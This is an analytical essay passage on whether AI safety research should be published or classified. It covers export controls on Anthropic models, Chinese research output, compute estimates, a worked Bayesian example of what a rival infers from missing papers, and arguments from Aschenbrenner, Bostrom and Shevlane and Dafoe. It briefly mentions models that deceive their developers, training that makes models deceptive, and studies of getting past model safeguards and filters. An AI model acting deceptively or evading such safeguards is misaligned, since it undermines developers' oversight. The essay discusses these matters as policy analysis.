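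The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about nuclear weapon design from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out. If a company tested its model's knowledge of bomb design without the government, it might produce secrets it had no right to hold, which helps explain why Anthropic needed help from the National Nuclear Security Administration.

The government can also impose a secrecy order on a private invention, as it did with thousands of patents after the war. But this requires a patent application, and safety researchers are more likely to publish a method or keep it as a trade secret than to patent it.

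Export controls can reach a private company much more quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension of export controls unprecedented. The department relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

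Anthropic responded to the order by withdrawing the models from everyone. An essay in the Harvard Law Review describes the order as a secret letter issued without warning, but Bloomberg published the letter four days later. The order would have been very difficult to hide for long, because every user lost access at once.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by 1 July the government was preparing to lift the controls.

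The letter concerned models, and the export rules do not normally restrict published research or fundamental research intended for publication. But safety researchers need models to study. If the controls had lasted, foreign researchers at Anthropic could have lost access to the systems they were testing, and some papers might never have been written. Readers would then have seen fewer safety papers even though the government had not classified any.

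### Chinese publication and secrecy

Chinese researchers publish a great deal of safety work in English. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts 588 articles from Tsinghua University, second among all organisations to Carnegie Mellon University's 646. Among companies, Microsoft had 326, Tencent 162 and Alibaba 125. Of the most cited tenth of articles, 18 percent had Chinese authors and 44 percent had American authors.

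Chinese authors are less common in AI safety than in AI research as a whole. This is weak evidence of secrecy, since it could just as well reflect what universities fund or what researchers find interesting. The count also includes only articles with an English title or abstract, so if Chinese scientists began publishing the same work only in Chinese, their output would appear to fall even though nobody was hiding it.

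China's state secrets law covers science and technology and gives officials broad powers to restrict research. A revision that took effect in 2024 added rules for "work secrets", which are less serious than state secrets but could still cause harm if released. Much less is known about how officials apply these rules to AI safety.

Papers can also seem to disappear when readers lose access to them. In 2023 CNKI, China's largest academic database, cut off some foreign subscribers from dissertations and conference proceedings. Subscribers who relied on it would have stopped seeing papers that were still available in China, much as a Soviet physicist might have missed journals that never reached the library.

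### Estimates of Anthropic's computing power

Laboratories also keep secret, for competitive reasons, how much computing power they use to train a model, which is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. Regulators want to know this number because several proposed rules apply only to models above a certain size.

The outside estimates for Anthropic were typically too high. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some of the most capable anywhere, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said many had used considerably fewer.

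Outsiders usually cannot measure training compute directly, so they often have to estimate it from what a model can do. Suppose a new model performs as well as one that would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train with last year's methods. If the laboratory has quietly made its training four times as efficient, the true figure is only 7.5 × 10²⁵, and an outsider who doesn't know about the improvement will wrongly place the model above a 10²⁶ threshold. Kaplan attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, so undisclosed efficiency gains probably account for a large part of the error in outsiders' estimates. The laboratories were withholding their methods as well as their compute figures, which made both hard to estimate.

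People making high estimates of training compute had been warned in March 2025, when Willison (2025) quoted a writer whom Anthropic had contacted after publication. The company told the writer that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It also said that future models would be much bigger, which may have encouraged people to keep guessing high.

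The mistake mattered for policy because Anthropic had supported a California safety law, SB 53, with 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for regulation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish now said that this threshold could miss some very capable models, and that the company had been recommending 10²⁵ for large developers since June. He accepted that publishing the figures would put Anthropic at some disadvantage against its competitors, but thought the issue had become too important to keep quiet about.

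Some outsiders began to revise their views within a day. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worried that the news undermined proposed international agreements to control AI by monitoring large computing centres, because dangerous models might soon need too little computing power for the monitoring to detect. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered only most of its models. The largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

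## What classifying AI safety research would tell a rival

Foreign rivals already read American AI safety research. If the US government classified some of it, a rival's analysts would notice the missing papers or read about the order in the press, and would want to know what had prompted the decision.

### Four possible reasons

Officials might classify safety research because:

- researchers have found a safety method that works, such as a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its developers
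- researchers have found a serious danger, such as a common training technique that makes models deceptive
- a result would help somebody attack a system or build a more capable one
- a general security policy covers the field, whatever researchers have found in it

These reasons can overlap. Developers can learn about a weakness from a study of how to get past a model's safeguards, but attackers can learn from the same study how to use it. Some safety methods also make models more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. But each reason would require a different response, so the analysts would have to estimate how likely each one was.

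### A worked example

The fission example had two possible explanations, a project and no project. With four explanations, the analysts multiply the starting probability of each by the chance that it would produce the silence they see, then divide each product by the sum of all four. All the numbers are illustrative.

Suppose the rival knows that the government has classified some safety research. Before its analysts look at which papers have stopped appearing, they think a general security policy is the most likely reason, because governments often restrict information without having discovered anything.

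| Reason | Starting belief | Chance that only one subfield stops | Belief if one subfield stops | Chance that the whole field stops | Belief if the whole field stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A method that works | 5 percent | 0.8 | 15 percent | 0.2 | 1 percent |
| A serious danger | 10 percent | 0.8 | 29 percent | 0.2 | 3 percent |
| Useful for attack or capability | 25 percent | 0.5 | 45 percent | 0.4 | 14 percent |
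| General security policy | 60 percent | 0.05 | 11 percent | 0.95 | 81 percent |

If one subfield stops, the products are 0.04, 0.08, 0.125 and 0.03, which add up to 0.275. The first two cover a safety discovery, meaning either a working method or a serious danger, so the chance of one is 0.12 ÷ 0.275, or about 44 percent. If the whole field stops, the products are 0.01, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.57, which add up to 0.70, and the chance falls to 0.03 ÷ 0.70, or about 4 percent.

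The analysts started at 15 percent. A selective silence almost triples that figure, and a blanket silence cuts it to less than a third.

A suspicious analyst would object that a government with something to hide might classify the whole field as cover. But if analysts raise the chance of this happening after a safety discovery from 20 to 60 percent, they still put the probability of a discovery at only 12 percent. That probability returns to 15 percent only if they think a government with a discovery would classify the whole field about 79 percent of the time.

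The estimate also depends on which subfield stops publishing. Few interpretability results would help an attacker directly, so if only interpretability papers vanished, the analysts might lower the 0.5 for attack or capability to 0.1. That would put the chance of a safety discovery at 69 percent. For research on biological weapons, they might raise the 0.5 to 0.9, which would put that chance at 32 percent. A security policy might well single out biological research too, which would lower the chance further.

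### How AI safety differs from fission

AI laboratories have far more commercial reason to withhold papers than American physicists had to withhold fission papers in 1940. The worked example left this out by assuming that the rival knew of a government order. Suppose instead that the analysts see the main laboratories stop publishing in one subfield and don't know who decided it. They think commercial secrecy and government intervention are equally likely, and that commercial secrecy would affect only a single subfield half the time. The chance of a safety discovery then falls from 44 to about 15 percent.

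The rival would also have many more sources than Flerov did. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that friends told him ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had emailed job offers to nearly everyone named on the paper about Google's Gemini model. He also describes an American indictment of a Google employee accused of taking AI code to China by pasting it into a notes application and saving the notes as PDFs.

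*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States could build advanced AI securely, treats foreign penetration as likely. Chinese researchers also work openly with American ones. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner on American safety papers, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. If the research were classified, Chinese co-authors would find out when their American colleagues stopped replying.

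A rival can also get evidence from released models by testing each new American model as soon as it goes on sale, whereas nobody could buy a sample of the Manhattan Project's work in 1943. If a secret method made models much harder to trick, the tests would show it. If the method only helped developers detect deception during training, customers might see no difference.

The missing papers would give a rival with good spies little new evidence that secret research existed. The rival could still use them to decide where its spies should look, because a gap in one subfield narrows the search to a few dozen authors.

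AI systems make the literature easier to monitor. One physicist in a library could not follow every safety article, but a language model could sort them all by subject, author and laboratory. It could also check whether authors who had stopped publishing safety research were now writing about something else, much as Peierls used lecture lists to keep track of German physicists.

Watching so many subjects would also produce false alarms. If a system tracks 200 subfields, and each has a 1 percent chance in any month of an unusual drop in publications by chance alone, it will flag about 24 such drops a year. A rival would need to investigate each one before taking it seriously.

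AI safety research is probably also easier to repeat than fission research was. Soviet physicists could not test much because their country had very little uranium. An AI laboratory already has models and computing power, and its AI systems can run many of the experiments. If a gap in publications suggested a discovery in interpretability, a rival could try a few hundred ideas there at modest cost. Secrecy might therefore delay a strong rival by months rather than years.

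Knowing that a fission bomb could work was worth a great deal. Building one required enormous factories, and governments hesitated to build them for a weapon that might fail. Hiroshima removed that doubt, and the Soviet project grew quickly afterwards. Safety experiments usually cost much less, so knowing that one has succeeded saves a rival less money. The exception would be a method most researchers had thought impossible, because news of its success could lead them to return to ideas they had dropped.

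A rival would also find it harder to know when it had succeeded with a safety method than with a bomb, because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that developers can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its capabilities, since they get more objective feedback on capabilities. A laboratory that tried to reproduce a secret safety method could end up with a weaker version and believe it had succeeded.

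### What a rival might do

If the rival's leaders decided that the Americans had a working safety method, they would try to copy or steal it. They might also speed up their own work, because they would think the Americans had one less reason to hold back.

A rival that suspected a serious danger should slow down or ask for talks, but it could not tell from the papers' disappearance what the danger was. If a common training technique made models deceptive, for example, the rival might keep using that technique while being careful about everything else. It could easily ask Washington, but officials who had just classified the answer might refuse to give it.

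A rival country that thought the classified result was useful for attack or for building more capable systems would probably race, and spend more on its own defences. If the classification came under a general security policy, the rival could treat it as routine, but it might still classify its own safety research in return, leaving both countries with fewer outside critics.

In the worked example, attack or capability is the most likely single explanation of a selective silence, at 45 percent, compared with 29 percent for a danger. A government that hid a danger it had found could therefore push its rival into racing when it most needed the rival to be careful. That makes it particularly unwise to classify a danger completely. Officials could withhold the details that would help an attacker and still tell other developers what to avoid.

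Disclosure can set off a race too. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most things people can, predicts that company leaders will hide their best systems for longer, partly for fear that disclosure would make competitors race harder to catch up. Its author guesses that laboratories already wait three to nine months to announce a new capability. The fear is reasonable when a company discloses a powerful new system, but much less so when it publishes a warning, because a warning gives competitors nothing to catch up with.

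### The case for secrecy

Aschenbrenner is mainly concerned with methods for building powerful AI. He wants laboratories to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and algorithmic secrets (the technical advances used to build it). He thought the secrets needed protection sooner than the weights, because researchers were already developing the ideas behind future systems.

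He estimates that better algorithms about triple what the same computing power can do each year. A country two years ahead in algorithms could then match a rival with ten times its computing power, and a country four years ahead could match one with a hundred times as much. He compares this with American export controls on chips, which he thinks raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs perhaps threefold.

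He also argues that a lead of one or two years would let American developers spend an extra six months making sure that a very powerful system was under control, while a lead of one or two months would not. He proposes that researchers work under close vetting and monitoring in the kind of secure rooms that governments use for classified material, and that teams be kept from learning one another's secrets. This would slow research, but he would rather work at 90 percent speed and keep the lead than work at full speed and have everything stolen.

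Aschenbrenner supports this with Fermi's carbon measurement, which was withheld. He thinks that withholding it left a German mistake uncorrected, and that the mistake "ultimately doomed" the German project. This is probably too strong. MIRI's *New report*, a summary of researcher Katja Grace's study of Szilard, says that his secrecy probably slowed the German project but may not have mattered much, because the project fell so far behind for other reasons.

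The events of 1939 are better evidence in favour of secrecy. Joliot's published estimate prompted scientists to contact their governments within days, while the missing papers supplied at most one argument in Flerov's letter to Kaftanov. The gap in the journals therefore did much less to alert other governments than publication had. This favours withholding a result that a rival could turn into a weapon, but it is no reason to withhold a safety method one would want the rival to use.

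Aschenbrenner's measures would restrict both kinds of result, because safety researchers study the same models in the same buildings. With nearly everything kept secret, a rival would learn little about any discovery from the missing papers, but the research would suffer. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that security strong enough to stop a hostile state is still far off and would slow safety research considerably.

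Laboratories could therefore publish less for several years while spies still get in. Outside safety researchers would lose access to results that the rival could steal. Aschenbrenner noted the problem in 2024, joking that American laboratories were sharing their advances with Chinese researchers but not with American ones. He would say this is a reason to start on security early. That's fair for algorithmic secrets, but until the security works, classifying safety methods mostly keeps them from people who would have helped.

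*Against Aschenbrenner* objects to treating AI as a national security contest, arguing that this helps create the dangerous race Aschenbrenner describes. How much this objection matters depends on what the rival already believes. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China's leaders had probably not yet grasped how important AGI would be. If he was right, a sudden American clampdown could have helped convince them. The objection was weaker by late 2026, because the US government had already publicly put export controls on Anthropic's models.

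### The case for publishing, and its costs

Bostrom writes that publishing safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided that it doesn't reveal too much else. But he argues that publishing algorithms and source code could be harmful in the long run, because it would narrow the gap between competitors near the end of a race to build extremely capable AI.

Bostrom supposes that a control method takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. A developer a year ahead of its nearest competitor could do this work and stay ahead, but one only a month ahead would have to skip the work or give up its lead. The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. So Bostrom agrees with Aschenbrenner that a lead can make it easier to develop AI safely. But Bostrom would still publish the safety techniques, which only works if researchers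 can describe them without revealing how to build the system.

He gives two reasons for thinking outsiders help more with safety than with capabilities. Staff who have convinced themselves that a system is safe need someone else to check. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety, because everyone benefits from it, while a company keeps much of the profit from a more capable product.

Shevlane and Dafoe are more doubtful about publishing. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), they ask whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. It helps an attacker who can use the result but could not have found it alone. It helps a defender only if a fix exists and the defender can get people to adopt it.

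Publishing a software flaw usually helps the defender, because a company can often write a fix in weeks and send it to every customer automatically. Publishing a flaw in a lock can help the attacker, because locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Many harms from AI are also hard to fix. For instance, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people cannot easily stop recognising each other by voice.

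Publishing a defence can also help an attacker. The team behind Grover, a program that writes fake news articles, used a detector to remove the articles it could recognise, which left those that were harder to detect. Anyone with a free copy of the detector could do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often than with software flaws. They set aside the other benefits of open science, which could still justify publishing.

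Their argument applies best to safety research on misuse. A detailed account of how a laboratory filters out questions about nuclear weapons would help somebody trying to get past the filter. The argument applies much less well to research on making a model honest. They note in an appendix that when a developer causes harm by accident, researchers can fix the technology itself. A careless developer who adopts a published fix becomes less dangerous.

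They also describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who can apply a result but could not discover it, and who therefore gain most from its publication. A leading foreign laboratory may be above this zone for many safety results, since it could find them itself. Classification would then hold back criminals and smaller states more than the strongest rival. These groups are also the least likely to study journals for gaps, so the signal matters little for them.

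### Sharing safety research with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues consider a further step, in which rival countries work together on AI safety. They identify four risks. Joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than one's own country, expose national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

They think verification is one of the more suitable subjects. It means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. A method for checking that figure need not help anyone build a better model. The work still has risks. Inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware, and a partner could build a secret way to fake compliance into the tools. They suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws. Classifying this research would defeat its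 purpose, since neither side would trust a tool that only the other had seen.

Shared protocols, such as common rules for reporting accidents and standards for protecting model weights, are also fairly safe because they mostly contain what everybody already knows.

Evaluations are harder to share. Testers have to draw out a model's best performance to find out whether it could help with a cyberattack, and their methods may also make it more capable. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Shared computing clusters are also risky because a partner could use them to train dangerous systems. But Bucknall and colleagues don't rule out joint work on either, and they regard tests for false or biased answers as much less sensitive than tests of cyberattack ability.

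These distinctions could also reduce what classification reveals. A government could announce in advance that it will classify detailed evaluations of biological, nuclear and cyber risks, whatever the results, and leave verification, protocols and most alignment research open. A rival could then infer little from the absence of those evaluations. Anthropic did roughly this with its tests for nuclear risks, announcing the testing but withholding the findings. Officials would have to resist making exceptions, because a sudden addition to the list of classified topics would be as conspicuous as the missing fission papers.

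### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States has given safety technology to an enemy before. Bucknall and colleagues, citing a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, write that in the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These are locks that prevent anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon.

The locks were originally meant for American weapons in Europe. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision in June 1962 to buy them for all nuclear weapons held by NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, officials wanted to stop an ally from seizing a weapon and to prevent "a psychotic attempt to fire one". Kennedy and his national security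 adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had halted weapons shipments to the allies until there were plans to install locks.

Kennedy's order shows why the Americans wanted locks on their own weapons, but it is not evidence of what they told Moscow. Bucknall and colleagues rely on Ding for that. Even if the Americans shared the designs, that alone would not show that Soviet weapons became safer. The reasoning Bucknall and colleagues describe is that an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill Americans, so both countries gained if Soviet weapons had locks too. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

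There was no steady run of open papers on nuclear locks that Soviet readers could have seen stop, so the Americans could probably have kept quiet about the locks without arousing suspicion. If they chose to explain them anyway, it was because they valued the Soviets having safer weapons more than they valued an advantage in locks.

The same argument applies to AI if a rival's system could get out of control and harm people in other countries. But many AI safety methods are part of how developers train the model, so they are harder to describe separately than a bomb's lock is. Methods for checking a training run or reporting an accident are easier to separate than reinforcement learning from human feedback.

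A rival might also distrust a safety method that American laboratories offered it. Beria suspected a trap when his spies obtained the British bomb report, and a rival laboratory could suspect that a method that made its models slower was intended to do that. Soviet engineers could test a lock by building it and trying to defeat it. An AI developer would have more trouble proving that a safety method worked, but could test it on its own models if the Americans published enough detail. American laboratories could make the offer more credible by using the method themselves and accepting the same loss of speed.
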